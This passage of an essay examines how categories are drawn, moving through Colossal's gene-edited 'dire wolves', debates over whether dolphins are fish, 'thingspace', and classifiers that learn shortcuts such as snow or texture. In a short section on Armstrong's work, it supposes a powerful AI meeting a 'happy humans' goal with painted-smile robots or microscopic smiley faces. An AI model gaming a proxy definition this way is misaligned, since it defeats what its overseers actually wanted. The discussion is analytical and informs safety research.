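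The remaining criterion is form. Beth Shapiro, Colossal's chief scientist, told New Scientist that the company uses the morphological species concept, according to Live Science's *'Our animals are gray wolves'*. Azevedo and Magalhães-Sant’Ana quote the company's lead researcher making the same defence, that its animals "have the key traits that make that lineage of organisms distinct".

Colossal's reliance on form has a precedent in palaeontology, where researchers usually have only bones and must identify extinct species by form. But form is an especially poor way to tell dire wolves from grey wolves. For much of the twentieth century, scientists placed the dire wolf in *Canis*, the grey wolf's genus, because the skeletons were so alike. DNA then indicated that the two had evolved similar bodies separately, and Perri and colleagues supported moving the dire wolf to its own genus, *Aenocyon*.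 Colossal calls its animals dire wolves because of their form, yet its website uses the name *Aenocyon dirus*, which researchers revived because form had misled them.

*US biotech firm announces birth of two more dire wolves* (The Straits Times, December 2026) gives the weights of Romulus and Remus, the two oldest pups, as 60.8 and 59.9 kilograms, about a third more than an average grey wolf. That fits the western dire wolf, which weighed about 60 kilograms. But Gedman and colleagues write that dire wolves were about as big as the largest living grey wolves, those of the north-western United States. Dire wolves differed more clearly in their larger jaw muscles and proportionately longer penis bone, so a match in those features would be better evidence than weight that the pups are dire wolves.

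Coyne objects that if looks are enough, one could produce a dire wolf by breeding dogs to be big and white. Colossal could answer that it copied actual dire wolf variants, which a dog breeder would not. The distinction is fair, but it makes the genes' origin part of the test, so the 14.6 million differences become relevant again.

Lamm told The Free Press that the animal "looks and acts, and is a dire wolf" and that it fills the same ecological niche. Some biologists do define species partly by niche, and Davinack and Daniels allow that an engineered population filling a dire wolf's ecological role might count as an ecological replacement. But these wolves live behind a fence, and the mammoths and giant ground sloths are extinct. Colossal accepts in its document on conservation guidelines that grey wolves now fill the dire wolf's role. The palaeobiologist David Gold adds, in the Oligonucleotide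 Therapeutics Society's *Genome Sequencing and Gene Editing Ancient DNA in a Living Species* (2025), that the pups will probably behave differently from real dire wolves because they have none to learn from.

### How the argument has gone since the announcement

On 18 April 2025 the International Union for Conservation of Nature's specialist group on canids concluded that the animals were neither dire wolves nor "proxies", the Union's term for living substitutes for an extinct species. The IUCN SSC Canid Specialist Group's *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025) reported no evidence that the pups' bodies and behaviour differed from a grey wolf's and resembled a dire wolf's. It added that nobody knows enough about how dire wolves looked and lived to make the comparison properly.

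The first reason is effective because it rests on form, the test that Colossal chose. It may have weakened a little since the pups grew up. Distractify's *The First Dire Wolves in 10,000 Years Just Turned Two*, a promotional article, reports that the pack's size and proportions match measurements from fossils. But to meet the specialists' standard, the animals would also have to differ from large grey wolves. The second reason would apply to almost any animal that died out before people could describe it. It is a good reason to doubt a company announcing success, but it also means that no future project of this kind could fully satisfy the specialists.

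Other independent scientists agreed. Philip Seddon, a zoologist who had chaired the Union's working group on proxies, told the Science Media Centre that the animals were "GMO wolves" and that extinction was still forever. Vincent Lynch, an evolutionary biologist at the University at Buffalo, told National Geographic in December 2026 that Colossal had made a genetically modified grey wolf.

Shapiro responds that critics are asking for the impossible, because nobody can make an animal genetically identical to an ancient dire wolf. She says the company wants only "functional versions of extinct species". She is right that an identical animal is impossible, but few of the critics demand one. They object to calling an animal a dire wolf when it has so little of what set dire wolves apart.

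Colossal has described the animals differently at different times. In the document on conservation guidelines, it calls them "proxy dire wolves" and concedes that significant genetic and physical differences from the original species are inevitable. Shapiro went further in May 2025, telling New Scientist, "Our animals are grey wolves with 20 edits that are cloned" (quoted in Boing Boing, 2025). She added that the company had said so from the beginning and that people were calling them dire wolves "colloquially".

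Coyne thinks that Shapiro first admitted the truth, then redefined "species" to take the admission back when it looked bad for the company. This doesn't quite fit the order of events, because according to Live Science she had already appealed to the morphological concept before that interview. A more charitable reading is that she thought throughout that the animals were grey wolves by descent and dire wolves by form. That position would be consistent, much like the answer "in a sense it is and in a sense it is not" that Tobia and colleagues offered people. But it is hard to reconcile with the word "colloquially", or with Colossal's claim on its website that it has "successfully restored a once-eradicated species".

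On 1 December 2026 the company announced two more pups, Baer and Ghost, cloned from a second grey wolf. National Geographic reports that the scientists made the same gene edits as before to learn whether they have equally large effects in a different wolf. This time Lamm dropped the qualifications and told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, "They are dire wolves." He called other people's choice of name "a question about words and taxonomy, not about biology". He is right that the animals stay the same whatever anyone calls them, but that makes his own label a choice of words too, and he can't claim that biology supports it while dismissing the alternatives as taxonomy.

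The label is spreading beyond the company, which the wolf researcher Joey Hinton had told The Wildlife Society was alone in calling the animals dire wolves. The Reuters report describes the dire wolf as the first species ever resurrected, and Kluger (2026), in *Two New Dire Wolf Puppies Boost Colossal Biosciences' Quest*, calls the new arrivals dire wolf pups without qualification. If this continues for long enough, many people will have learned the term from these animals rather than from fossils. "Dire wolf" might then have two senses, as "jade" covers two minerals, and biologists would still need to say which one they meant.

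### What depends on the name

Some questions about the animals can be answered without deciding their species. Azevedo and Magalhães-Sant’Ana worry that three wolves are too small a pack, with too little chance to form social bonds or hunt large prey together, and point out that this holds whether the pups are grey wolves or dire wolves. The name matters more for other questions, such as what temperatures suit the animals, which depends on whether the edits gave them bodies built for the cold. Azevedo and Magalhães-Sant’Ana also argue that uncertainty about what the animals are makes it harder to apply consistent obligations and regulations to them, and they consider European law ineffective for such cases.

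In the United States, the Endangered Species Act of 1973 protects the species on a government list. Under the Act, "species" includes subspecies and any distinct population of a vertebrate species "which interbreeds when mature". That phrase draws on the interbreeding concept, but the Act gives no other test for telling species apart, and it does not mention hybrids. Government lawyers advised in 1977 that the Act did not protect hybrids, and withdrew that advice in 1990. In 1996 the agencies that run the Act proposed protecting hybrid offspring that resembled the listed parent more closely than they resembled an intermediate between the two parents. The agencies never adopted the proposal, so officials have had to decide case by case. When wildlife managers released eight female pumas from Texas in 1995 to rescue the inbred Florida panther, the mixed descendants kept the panther's protection.

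Congress passed the Act long before anyone could edit a wolf's genes, and its definition of a species does not settle how to classify a gene-edited animal. In April 2025 the list covered grey wolves in most of the contiguous United States but did not include the dire wolf, which died out thousands of years ago. If officials treated the pups as edited grey wolves, they could argue that the grey wolf's protection covered the pups. If they accepted Colossal's label, the pups would presumably lack that protection until the government listed dire wolves separately.

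This makes little practical difference for five animals that live on a guarded reserve and that the company does not plan to release. It would matter more for an endangered species that conservationists had edited to help it survive. The canid specialists think that gene editing might one day remove harmful mutations from small, inbred populations. If any edit removed an animal from its species, a red wolf edited to treat an inherited disease could lose its legal protection. If no number of edits did, a company could keep a listed species' name for an animal that had lost most of what made the species distinct. A sensible rule would have to fall between these extremes, and laypeople's intuitions are little help in finding it, since Braisby's students split about evenly over heavily modified salmon.

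The announcement also became part of a political argument about the endangered species list. Doug Burgum, the US Secretary of the Interior, whose department runs most of the programme, welcomed the "revival of the dire wolf" in a statement that Colossal displays on its website. He wrote that "innovation—not regulation" had produced American greatness, and that de-extinction could become a bedrock of conservation. On X he compared the list to the Hotel California, because species enter it and never leave, and said that 97% of those added were still there. He hoped that the list would become unnecessary and wanted the country to celebrate removals instead of additions, but he did not name a species that the government could remove because of the wolves' birth.

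The 97% figure is weak evidence that the list has failed, because species can take decades to recover and one still on the list has not been declared extinct. Burgum's hopes for de-extinction also depend on what Colossal made. If the pups are dire wolves, a government might be able to bring back a species it let die out. But their birth gives no reason to think so if they are grey wolves with 20 edits.

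The canid specialists warned that claims to have reversed extinction could weaken the case for protecting living species and their habitats, and that making imitation dire wolves might threaten the conservation status of real grey wolves in the United States. Colossal partly agrees. In its document on conservation guidelines, it argues that the extraordinary effort needed to reverse an extinction makes protecting living species more urgent.

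## Whether dolphins are fish: the purpose of a category

Courts sometimes have to settle questions like the one about Lamm's wolves, which he dismissed as a matter of words. *Cetacean semantics* (Phillips, 2014) describes an 1818 case in which a New York jury had to decide whether whale oil was fish oil. State law required inspectors to check "fish oils", but Samuel Judd, an oil merchant, refused to pay for the inspection of three kegs of sperm whale oil he had bought. Comparative anatomists had begun to classify animals by their internal organs in the late eighteenth century, according to *Cutting the World at Its Joints* (Najafi and Burnett, 2007). A leading naturalist testified for Judd "that a whale is no more a fish than a man", but the jury found against Judd.

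Phillips argues that the case was really about what the law meant by "fish oil". In everyday English in 1818, the word "fish" included whales, and the inspector's lawyer said that words in a law for the whole community should mean what the community meant by them. Judd's lawyers answered that the law regulated merchants, who never sold whale oil as "fish oil". The legislature soon rewrote the law to exclude whale oil.

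A generation later, as Phillips notes, the philosopher John Stuart Mill held that whether a whale counts as a fish depends on why we are asking. That sounds sensible, but it's unclear how much freedom it gives us to choose our categories. Recent debate about this has mostly used dolphins as the example.

### King Solomon's two ministries

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2014), in *The Categories Were Made For Man, Not Man For The Categories*, imagines a time traveller who tells King Solomon that a whale is not a fish, because whales have tiny hairs and their genes are closer to a cow's than to a herring's. Solomon's word *dag* covers finned creatures that swim in the sea, and *behemah* covers legged creatures that walk on land. Solomon cares about which ministry should manage the whale oil, not about the hairs. The Ministry of Dag has the ships, while the Ministry of Behemah has hunters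 on horseback.

For Alexander, whether whales have hairs and how closely they are related to herring are plain facts, and Solomon could be wrong about either. But Alexander thinks that "whales are not a kind of fish" is negotiable, like a national border, which can be stupid but not false. A category containing herring, dragonflies and asteroids would be stupid because it would serve nobody's goals. On this view, biologists use ancestry to break ties because they care about ancestry, and a king with a fleet could use habitat instead.

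Some readers took Alexander to mean that people can define words however they like. He later added a note (in December 2019, according to *Containment Thread on the Motivation and Political Context*) saying that definitions have consequences, such as confusion and opportunities for deception, and that facts about the world usually leave only a few plausible definitions. This is a large concession, and it raises the question of how those facts narrow the choice.

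### Soares's argument from ancestry

In June 2021 Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-risk nonprofit, argued on Twitter that people have to go through contortions to believe that dolphins aren't fish. The programmer Zack Davis quotes the argument in *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins* (2021). Suppose we define fish strictly by ancestry, as the most recent common ancestor of everything that is clearly a fish, plus all its descendants. Dolphins are then fish, but so are frogs, birds and people. A lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a salmon, so any complete branch of the family tree that includes the lungfish and the salmon also includes the cow.

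Soares thinks this result is absurd, and concludes that "fish" should follow visible features that matter to people. The natural meaning is then something like "swimming creature", which includes dolphins, so they are fish on either approach.

A third approach is to name a branch of the evolutionary tree but leave out some of its smaller branches. Davis points out in *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* (2021) that people often do this. "Monkeys" leaves out the apes and "reptiles" usually leaves out the birds, although apes descend from monkeys and birds from reptiles. "Fish" can likewise leave out the animals that moved onto land and all their descendants, including dolphins, because life on land changed them so much. Counting dolphins as fish, but not cows, would mean grouping animals from distant parts of the tree.

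Soares had already called this category awkward, in a comment on Davis's first reply, because it puts lungfish with lampreys but leaves out sea turtles. He doubted that it helped him when he watched an ocean documentary. Davis grants that such a viewer may not need anything better than "swimming creature", but thinks that a vet or a zoologist would. A category can be awkward without being inconsistent, so one can accept the first half of Soares's argument without accepting the second.

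Soares had also been half joking. In the same exchange of comments, he said he largely agreed with Davis's objections and wasn't much attached to either view of "fish". He still rejected the idea that ancestry is the one true way to sort living things, which he thinks children absorb without noticing. He also still thought people should be wary of anyone who offers to refine their concepts, in case that person is really taking them away.

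### How much "mammal" tells us about a dolphin

Davis's main argument is that a category is worth having to the extent that it helps people predict. If a woman emails a friend that she saw a dolphin, the friend can infer much about the animal from that seven-letter word. An animal inherits its genome from its ancestors, and the genome influences nearly all its other features, so close relatives tend to be alike in many ways. Animals that adapted to water independently are alike mainly in the features that swimming requires.

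Suppose someone who has never heard of dolphins has to guess ten facts about them. He can base his guesses on a typical fish if he knows only that dolphins swim in the sea, or on a typical land mammal if he knows only that they are mammals.

| Feature | Guess from swimming | Guess from "mammal" | Dolphin | Correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat | water | land | water | swimming |
| Body | streamlined | not streamlined | streamlined | swimming |
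| Limbs | fins | legs | flippers and fins | swimming |
| Breathing | gills | lungs | lungs | mammal |
| Blood | cold | warm | warm | mammal |
| Birth | eggs | live young | live young | mammal |
| Milk | no | yes | yes | mammal |
| Heart | two chambers | four chambers | four chambers | mammal |
| Hair | none | some | a few, around birth | mammal |
| Eyelids | no | yes | yes | mammal |

"Mammal" gives the better guess in seven cases and "fish" in three. The guesses are only rules of thumb, but some are reliable. In an earlier essay, *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019), Davis notes that 97% of known fish species lay eggs, so anyone who classifies dolphins as fish will confidently but wrongly expect them to lay eggs.

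The score depends on how we list the traits, just as the majority rule's result for the dog-like cat depended on what counted as one criterion. If we split "fins" into flippers, a back fin and a tail fin, and "streamlined" into a smooth trunk, no visible neck and no outer ears, the score is tied at seven each.

Davis has a good answer to this, which is that the important features are the ones nobody had thought to list. A naturalist who grouped dolphins with cows because both give milk would have been right about the chambers of the heart, the three small bones in the ear and, eventually, the DNA, while one who grouped them with herring because both have fins would have been wrong about all three. We can't score the two groupings exactly, because nobody can list every feature an animal has, but only a very unusual set of undiscovered features would favour grouping dolphins with herring.

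People noticed the pattern before the theory of evolution. Aristotle listed whales and dolphins separately from fishes in the fourth century BC. German speakers were calling the bat a "flutter mouse" by about the tenth century, so they seem to have thought of it as a mouse that flies. Davis uses these cases to argue against the idea that pedants invented the distinction after Darwin. The cases don't show that most people made the distinction, and the New York jury evidently didn't.

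### What a net will catch

Suppose a skipper wants to know which animals a net will bring up. Only the first two rows of the table matter much for this, and grouping animals by whether they swim does better on both. "Mammal" is nearly useless here, since most mammals live nowhere near the sea. The nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell, whom Phillips quotes, made the same point about whaling. He thought we must not call whales fish when discussing their internal structure, but may do so in anything connected with the whale fishery, because people catch whales much as they catch fish.

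Once the net closes, the skipper may also want to know how long the catch will survive under water. A cod can go on breathing in the net, but a dolphin drowns if it can't reach the surface. A crew that wants to release dolphins alive therefore has to know that they breathe air, which the category "swimming creature" doesn't convey. Similarly, the family's everyday description of the cat left out the fact that made the flea treatment potentially fatal.

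Davis accepts that the most useful category depends on context. He grants that ancient sailors had good reason to want one word for salmon, sharks and dolphins, and that "fish" can have a looser second sense that covers water animals in general. But he objects to abolishing the narrower sense, which millions of people use.

A commenter on *Blood Is Thicker Than Water*, apparently Alexander, then asked Davis about whales that had adapted to the sea for another billion years and now resembled fish in 99% of ways and land mammals in 1%. Would we still have to class them by ancestry? Davis said no, because categories should give useful information. So he treats shared ancestry as very good evidence that animals are alike, and would stop relying on it if it stopped being good evidence.

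After these concessions, the two sides disagree less about dolphins than they first seemed to. The skipper knows what he wants to find out and can pick a category for it, but speakers usually don't know what their listeners will want to find out, so they do better with categories that help answer many questions fairly well. That seems to be the best reason for not calling dolphins fish in ordinary speech, and Mill could have accepted it.

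### Purposes other than prediction

A deeper disagreement concerns which purposes should count. Alexander's border analogy includes a tiny piece of Turkish territory inside Syria, which Turkey keeps because an ancestor of the Ottoman Turks is buried there. He thinks a category can make room for an exception like this when it matters enough to people. His essay uses whales and borders to argue that we may let self-identification decide who counts as a man or a woman, and Davis wrote *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* as a reply to it. (Soares said that his own thread had nothing to do with gender.)

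Davis distinguishes between a political map that shows no mountains and a map of mountains that omits Everest because the mapmaker's sister died there. Leaving mountains off a political map is a choice about what to describe, whereas the mapmaker who omits Everest has let the wish for a certain answer change the description.

He also gives an example of how redrawing a boundary can make predictions worse. Suppose some objects, which he calls Foos, cluster around (1, 2, 3) on three measurements, and others cluster around (2, 4, 6). If someone extends "Foo" to cover both clusters, and the clusters are equally common, the average Foo becomes (1.5, 3, 4.5). A person who measures 2 on the first scale and relies on the new category for the other two will predict 3 and 4.5, when the right answers are about 4 and 6. If she predicts 4 and 6 anyway, she is still using the old category and has only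 changed what she calls it.

This is a sound argument that such a change either makes predictions worse or is only verbal. But that doesn't mean nobody should ever make one, because people use words for more than prediction. The law on fish oil, for example, existed to decide whose barrels the inspectors could open. How much accuracy to give up for some other good is a question about values. Davis's arithmetic can't answer it, but it can show that some accuracy is lost.

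### Dupré's many real kinds

The philosopher of science John Dupré, in *Are Whales Fish?*, doubts that biologists and ordinary speakers are competing. He thinks everyday classifications serve different purposes from scientific ones and may pick out kinds that are just as real. In his example, biologists have no reason to group together all the species that people call onions, but there are presumably objective facts about those plants that make them good for flavouring stews.

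"Mammal" came into everyday speech from science, so Dupré accepts that biologists can tell us what all mammals have in common. "Fish" is a much older word, and he thinks biologists can't do the same for fish. Even the usual textbook definition, a cold-blooded water animal with gills, fits some fish badly. Some tuna keep their bodies up to 20 degrees warmer than the water around them, and one lungfish gets only about 10% of its oxygen from water through its gills. On this view, whales being mammals has no bearing on whether they are fish. We could have taught children that whales are mammalian fish, and they would still have learned that whales produce milk.

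Dupré nonetheless concedes that whales are no longer fish. Almost all educated speakers now refuse to call them fish, and he takes that to be decisive for an everyday word. But he thinks people changed their usage because they wrongly believed that scientists had discovered what a fish is.

His view still requires the members of a category to share something that matters to someone. Onions share something that matters to cooks, but herring, dragonflies and asteroids don't seem to share anything like that. Davis also accepts that categories can overlap, so the two differ mainly over whether ancestry deserves special treatment. The table supports Davis's view if we want to know many things about an animal. But a cook making a stew wants to know only one or two things about an onion, and more facts about its relatives won't help.

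### Categories as clusters of points

Davis's example of the Foos relies on a picture often used for categories, in which each feature is a number and each thing is a point. With two features, such as length and weight, we could plot animals on a sheet of paper. Ten features need ten dimensions, which we can't draw, but we can calculate distances in the same way. Similar things lie close together, and a category is a group of points with fairly empty space around it. Boyd's property clusters would appear as groups of this kind.

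The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called this imaginary space "thingspace". In his description, robins and sparrows are at the centre of the bird cluster, penguins and ostriches further out, and Abraham Lincoln very far away.

Davis uses three points with ten coordinates each to show how one thing can belong to two clusters. He doesn't label them, but they fit the dolphin well:

| Animal | First three coordinates | Other seven coordinates |
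|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 1, 1, 1 | all 0 |
| Tuna | 1, 1, 1 | all 2 |
| Cow | 3, 3, 3 | all 0 |

The dolphin and the tuna have the same first three coordinates. Over all ten, the dolphin is closer to the cow, at √12 (about 3.5), than to the tuna, at √28 (about 5.3). If the skipper cares mostly about swimming and stretches the first three scales to three times their length, the dolphin is closer to the tuna, which is still 5.3 away, while the cow is now about 10.4 away. We weight the features according to our purposes, but the animals' traits determine their positions on each scale.

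### Filling in the gaps

Someone with enough power could also change where the points fall. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, explores this in *Declustering, reclustering, and filling in thingspace*. To stop penguins from being birds, Armstrong imagines filling the world with "panguens", new animals that live in cold places, waddle on land and swim well. Most are mammals that bear live young, and some lay eggs but suckle their young, as a platypus does. Some feat of genetic engineering lets them all breed with one another and with penguins. There are many intermediate forms, some differing from penguins only in small details.

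The penguins haven't changed, but a newcomer to this world would naturally group them with the panguens. A pedant might call penguins "bird-like panguens".

Armstrong then imagines changing the world so that Abraham Lincoln counts as a bird. He fills the space between birds and people with hybrids, which creates a category of bird-humans. Lincoln is still obviously a mammal, so Armstrong also adds hybrids between lizards and every kind of mammal except humans. Every other kind of mammal now has a lizard version, a shared feature that Lincoln lacks.

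People already do something like this on a small scale. Davis imagines an economy in which two-thirds of jobs have low pay and a modest title, and the rest have high pay and a grand title. Applicants can infer a job's pay level from its title, which provides about 0.92 bits of information. Then employers give grand titles to half of the low-paid jobs, filling a region of the space that had been empty. The title now provides only about 0.25 bits, and an applicant who sees "vice president" has an even chance of low pay.

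This complicates Davis's view that our values may affect which features we look at, but the structure we find among them depends on the world. That is true of a naturalist watching dolphins, but less so of someone who can breed, build or edit new things, because that person's values can also shape the structure.

Armstrong worries about powerful AI systems. If we tell one to make humans happy, and we define happy humans by their smiles and hormone levels, it could build little robots with painted smiles and some hormones around the processor. The definition worked well enough for the things that existed when we wrote it, but the more new things a system can make, the less we can infer from that past success.

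### Whether ancestry can hold the line

A commenter on Armstrong's essay suggested in defence that penguins are birds because they descend from birds, and that their ancestry stays the same however many panguens a laboratory makes. The commenter would reverse Armstrong's description by calling panguens hybrids descended from penguins and mammals, rather than calling penguins a sort of panguen.

This does keep penguins classified as birds, but it works less well for panguens, as the commenter partly acknowledged. Nearly all wild species descended from a single earlier species, but genetic engineers can combine several. Colossal's wolves were easy to classify by descent because all their recent ancestors were grey wolves. A panguen has both birds and mammals among its ancestors, so the rule "whatever descends from birds is a bird" would make it a bird, and the same reasoning would also make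 it a mammal.

Another commenter objected that if we want an AI system to increase the number of happy humans, we can't require that those humans originate independently of the system, because its job is to affect how many there are. The first commenter proposed a weaker condition, that a happy human's origin must be causally downstream from humans. But the system could meet that condition by making microscopic smiley faces, if it copied their exact shape from real people. Laboratory HeLa cells meet it even more literally because they descend from Henrietta Lacks, but nobody would count a dish of them as a happy human.

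Ancestry works as a test for wild birds because we know roughly what sort of history produces a bird, and nobody steered that history to pass our test. A system that makes new creatures can choose their ancestry, though it can't change the ancestry of existing ones.

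## Small black dogs: how a sorting rule fails in a new environment

A test for membership can also fail without anyone making new creatures, if the person who relies on it goes somewhere else. In 2023 Stuart Armstrong, who had imagined the panguens, described people who grow up where every dog is small and black and nothing else of that size is black. They could identify dogs without error by looking for small black things. The test fails when they see more of the world, which contains white poodles and black rocks.

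### Three kinds of definition and a sorting rule

Armstrong begins with three ways of defining a word. An intensional definition explains a concept in terms of other concepts, as in "bachelors are unmarried males". An extensional definition lists all the members, as a treaty might list the countries in the European Union. An ostensive definition only points to examples, which is how most children learn "cat" and "dog". Extensional and ostensive definitions are easy to confuse because both name members, but only an extensional definition names all of them.

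Training an image classifier on labelled photographs is similar to ostensive definition, which is teaching a word by pointing at examples. One of Armstrong's readers pointed out that the learner also gets information from everything nobody labels "dog". When a father points at a dog in the street, he also conveys that the bicycles and lamp posts around it are not dogs.

Armstrong calls "small and black" a distinction, although it looks like an intensional definition. A distinction is a rule that separates members from non-members in one environment without defining membership. The same reader gave the example of picking out trees as green, leafy, tall things. That rule works in the local park but would fail in Tolkien's Fangorn Forest, where some of the tall leafy things walk and talk.

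Armstrong thinks people often mistake a distinction for a definition. One of his examples is the claim that being male means having a Y chromosome. The rule sorts people fairly well, but he argues that if it were the definition, nobody before the twentieth century would have known what maleness was. Putnam would not accept this, since he thought Archimedes could talk about gold without knowing about protons. Armstrong's stronger objection is that the rule fails for birds, whose sex depends on different chromosomes, and nobody who learns this concludes that cockerels aren't male.

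Armstrong also takes that reaction as evidence that people have something besides the rule. When they meet a counterexample, they usually reject it at once and repair the rule afterwards, as Plato is supposed to have done when Diogenes produced a plucked chicken.

### The same account in symbols

Armstrong writes Ω for the universe of possible objects and E for the environment, which is the part of Ω that the learner expects to meet. S is the set of examples. The learner extends S to a natural category within E, written here as S(E). In the story, S(E) is all the dogs in the neighbourhood, including those that nobody pointed at. Each set lies inside the next:

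S ⊂ S(E) ⊂ E ⊂ Ω

The distinction assigns 1 to everything in S(E) and 0 to everything else in E. Only one list of answers fits this description, but many procedures produce it. "Is it small and black?", "Does it bark?" and "Were its parents dogs?" all have the same answers in the neighbourhood, so we can't tell which procedure a learner is using by testing it there. Similarly, we couldn't use ordinary cats to tell the genome, majority and purpose rules apart.

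When the environment grows from E to a larger environment E′, the learner can either extend the examples again, to S(E′), or apply the old procedure to the new objects. Armstrong claims that the results may be very different. He thinks that neural networks typically apply the old procedure when their inputs are out of distribution, or unlike their training examples, but that we usually wanted them to extend the examples.

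Suppose the first environment has 20 small black dogs and nothing else that is both small and black, so the rule is perfect there. The new environment adds 30 white poodles and 50 small black rocks, and the rule sorts all 80 wrongly.

| Object | Number | By the old rule | By extending the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small black dogs | 20 | dog | dog |
| White poodles | 30 | not a dog | dog |
| Small black rocks | 50 | dog | not a dog |

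The old rule classifies 20 of these 100 objects correctly. Tossing a coin would get about 50 right, and so would calling nothing a dog. The rule now misses 30 of the 50 dogs, and 50 of the 70 objects it counts as dogs are rocks.

How often the rule fails depends on what the learner encounters. With only one poodle and one rock, the same rule would be right 20 times out of 22, or 91%, and the learner might blame the two mistakes on bad luck. The learner could not have predicted either result from the rule's perfect record at home.

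### Why a child wouldn't call a rock a dog

Armstrong agrees with the objection that no child would make this mistake, however few dogs she had seen, because people don't extend a category from its examples alone. A girl who meets her first dog already knows about living things that move around, so she puts the dog in that wider category and applies much of what she knows about the category to the dog. Nobody has to teach her separately that today's dog is the same one as yesterday's. People can also learn from words that larger dogs are more aggressive, without meeting any large aggressive dogs.

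This answers the objection, but it also means that the "natural" extension of the examples depends on what the learner already knows. Armstrong assumes for simplicity that there is one natural extension, though he grants that there could be many candidates. The assumption is harmless for poodles and rocks, because we already agree about them, but it matters for an animal with a cat's body and a dog's genome, because people who know all the same facts could disagree about whether it is a cat. His account explains well how a learner can misclassify things we agree about, but it doesn't determine how to classify cases like this one.

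Armstrong compares the problem to judging nail factories by the total weight of their output. Weight may be a good way to tell productive factories from unproductive ones, but if the government makes it the target, managers can make each nail much heavier, which doesn't help the people who buy nails. The managers create a new environment, much as Armstrong's engineers did when they filled the world with panguens, while the dog owners came across one by accident. The managers are probably more likely to make a rule fail, since they have a reason to look for cases where it does.

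### Whether the order of new cases matters

Armstrong also argues that the category a learner ends up with can depend on the order in which it encounters new cases. Suppose the learner starts with small black dogs. A second environment, E₁, adds wolves and Saint Bernards. A third, E₂, has every type of dog and many other animals.

A learner who goes straight to E₂ would arrive at the ordinary category of dogs. A learner who goes to E₁ first might decide that wolves and Saint Bernards are both dogs. If she gets used to this and then extends her enlarged category to E₂, she may end up with a category of "dog-wolves". If she had decided in E₁ that Saint Bernards were not dogs, she might have ended up with "small-dogs" instead. So extending S to E₁ and then extending the result to E₂ need not give S(E₂), which Armstrong calls non-transitivity.

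One reader found the general claim plausible but was less convinced by the dog example, though they couldn't think of a more intuitive one. The doubt seems reasonable, because in E₂ the learner would see many dogs living with people and many wolves living without them, and she might well notice that she had put two groups together. The example works only if she treats her earlier decision about wolves as final.

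A simpler example shows that the claim can be true. Suppose a learner knows one dog, which weighs 10 kilograms. She accepts a new animal as a dog if its weight is within 20 kilograms of the average for the dogs she has accepted so far. If she first meets a 28-kilogram animal, she accepts it and the average rises to 19, so she then accepts a 38-kilogram animal too. If she meets the 38-kilogram animal first, she rejects it, because it is 28 kilograms heavier than the only dog she knows.

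The order wouldn't matter if she always compared new animals with the first dog, because she would exclude the heavier animal in either order. It also wouldn't matter here if she rechecked the animals she had rejected, because she would then include the heavier one.

Armstrong describes another such condition in a footnote. If the learner's examples already include some wolves, and enough other examples to suggest the enlarged category, she arrives at "dog-wolves" even when she goes straight to E₂. The stop in E₁ matters only because it changes which animals she treats as examples. This makes the problem more practical, because a few doubtful labels in a training set could have the same effect as that stop.

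There is a little evidence that people are susceptible to such effects. Students were slightly more willing to call the contaminated aliens Tristals after seeing an intermediate stage.

### Snow, grass and elephant skin

The best-known trained system with a rule like "small and black" is a classifier that used snow to distinguish wolves from huskies. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) explains that the classifier's makers intended this, and picked its 20 training pictures by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

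The researchers tested whether people would notice that the classifier relied on snow. They showed people ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow labeled a wolf and a wolf without snow labeled a husky. More than a third of the people trusted the classifier, and a little less than half mentioned snow as a possible cue. Trust fell substantially after they saw which parts of the pictures had led to the predictions.

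The case shows that a system can learn such a rule, but because the researchers rigged the training set, it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) examined a network that nobody had rigged and that had to tell Siberian huskies from Alaskan malamutes. Many of the cues it used were parts of the dog's head, but they also included grass and the tops of human heads, which have nothing to do with a dog's breed. Presumably the photographs of one breed had more people or more grass in them.

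Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested for such rules more systematically in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). They studied convolutional neural networks, then the standard type for recognising images, trained on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet. They made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another. One had the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. For the unaltered cat photograph, the top answer from a network called ResNet-50 was "tabby cat". For the altered version, it gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and "cat" was not among its top three answers.

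People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and chose from 16 categories. The researchers told them there was no right or wrong answer. The table covers only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

| Who answered | Went by shape | Went by texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

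Texture distinguished objects very well in the environment where the networks had learned. Geirhos and colleagues also tested a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show most shapes. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, its top five guesses included the right label 70% of the time. When the researchers repainted the collection in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer identified the object, a network of the same design scored only 10%. ResNet-50, when trained on the repainted pictures, learned to go by shape in 81% of cases. The texture rule therefore came largely from the training pictures, and this kind of network didn't have to learn it.

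In *AI's vision problem*, Arryn Robbins, a professor at the University of Richmond, explains that a system learning to label cats and elephants needs only to find patterns that lead to the right label. Robbins points out that the task doesn't require the system to learn how cats and elephants are related, or how either fits into the rest of the world. Armstrong gives a similar explanation of why a child would do better with the rocks.

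*Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) later noted that the pictures seemed to contain much more texture than shape, partly because the texture covered the background as well as the object. As the researchers faded that background to white, ResNet-50's preference for texture fell steadily. So a figure such as 77.9% partly depends on how the pictures were made. But people nearly always went by shape when they saw the same pictures, so the criticism still leaves a large difference between people and the network to explain.

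*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) distinguishes how much information about shape a network represents from how much that information affects its output. A network could in principle represent the outline of a cat and still classify the image as an elephant. The same distinction has come up again with newer systems.

### Dogs with five legs

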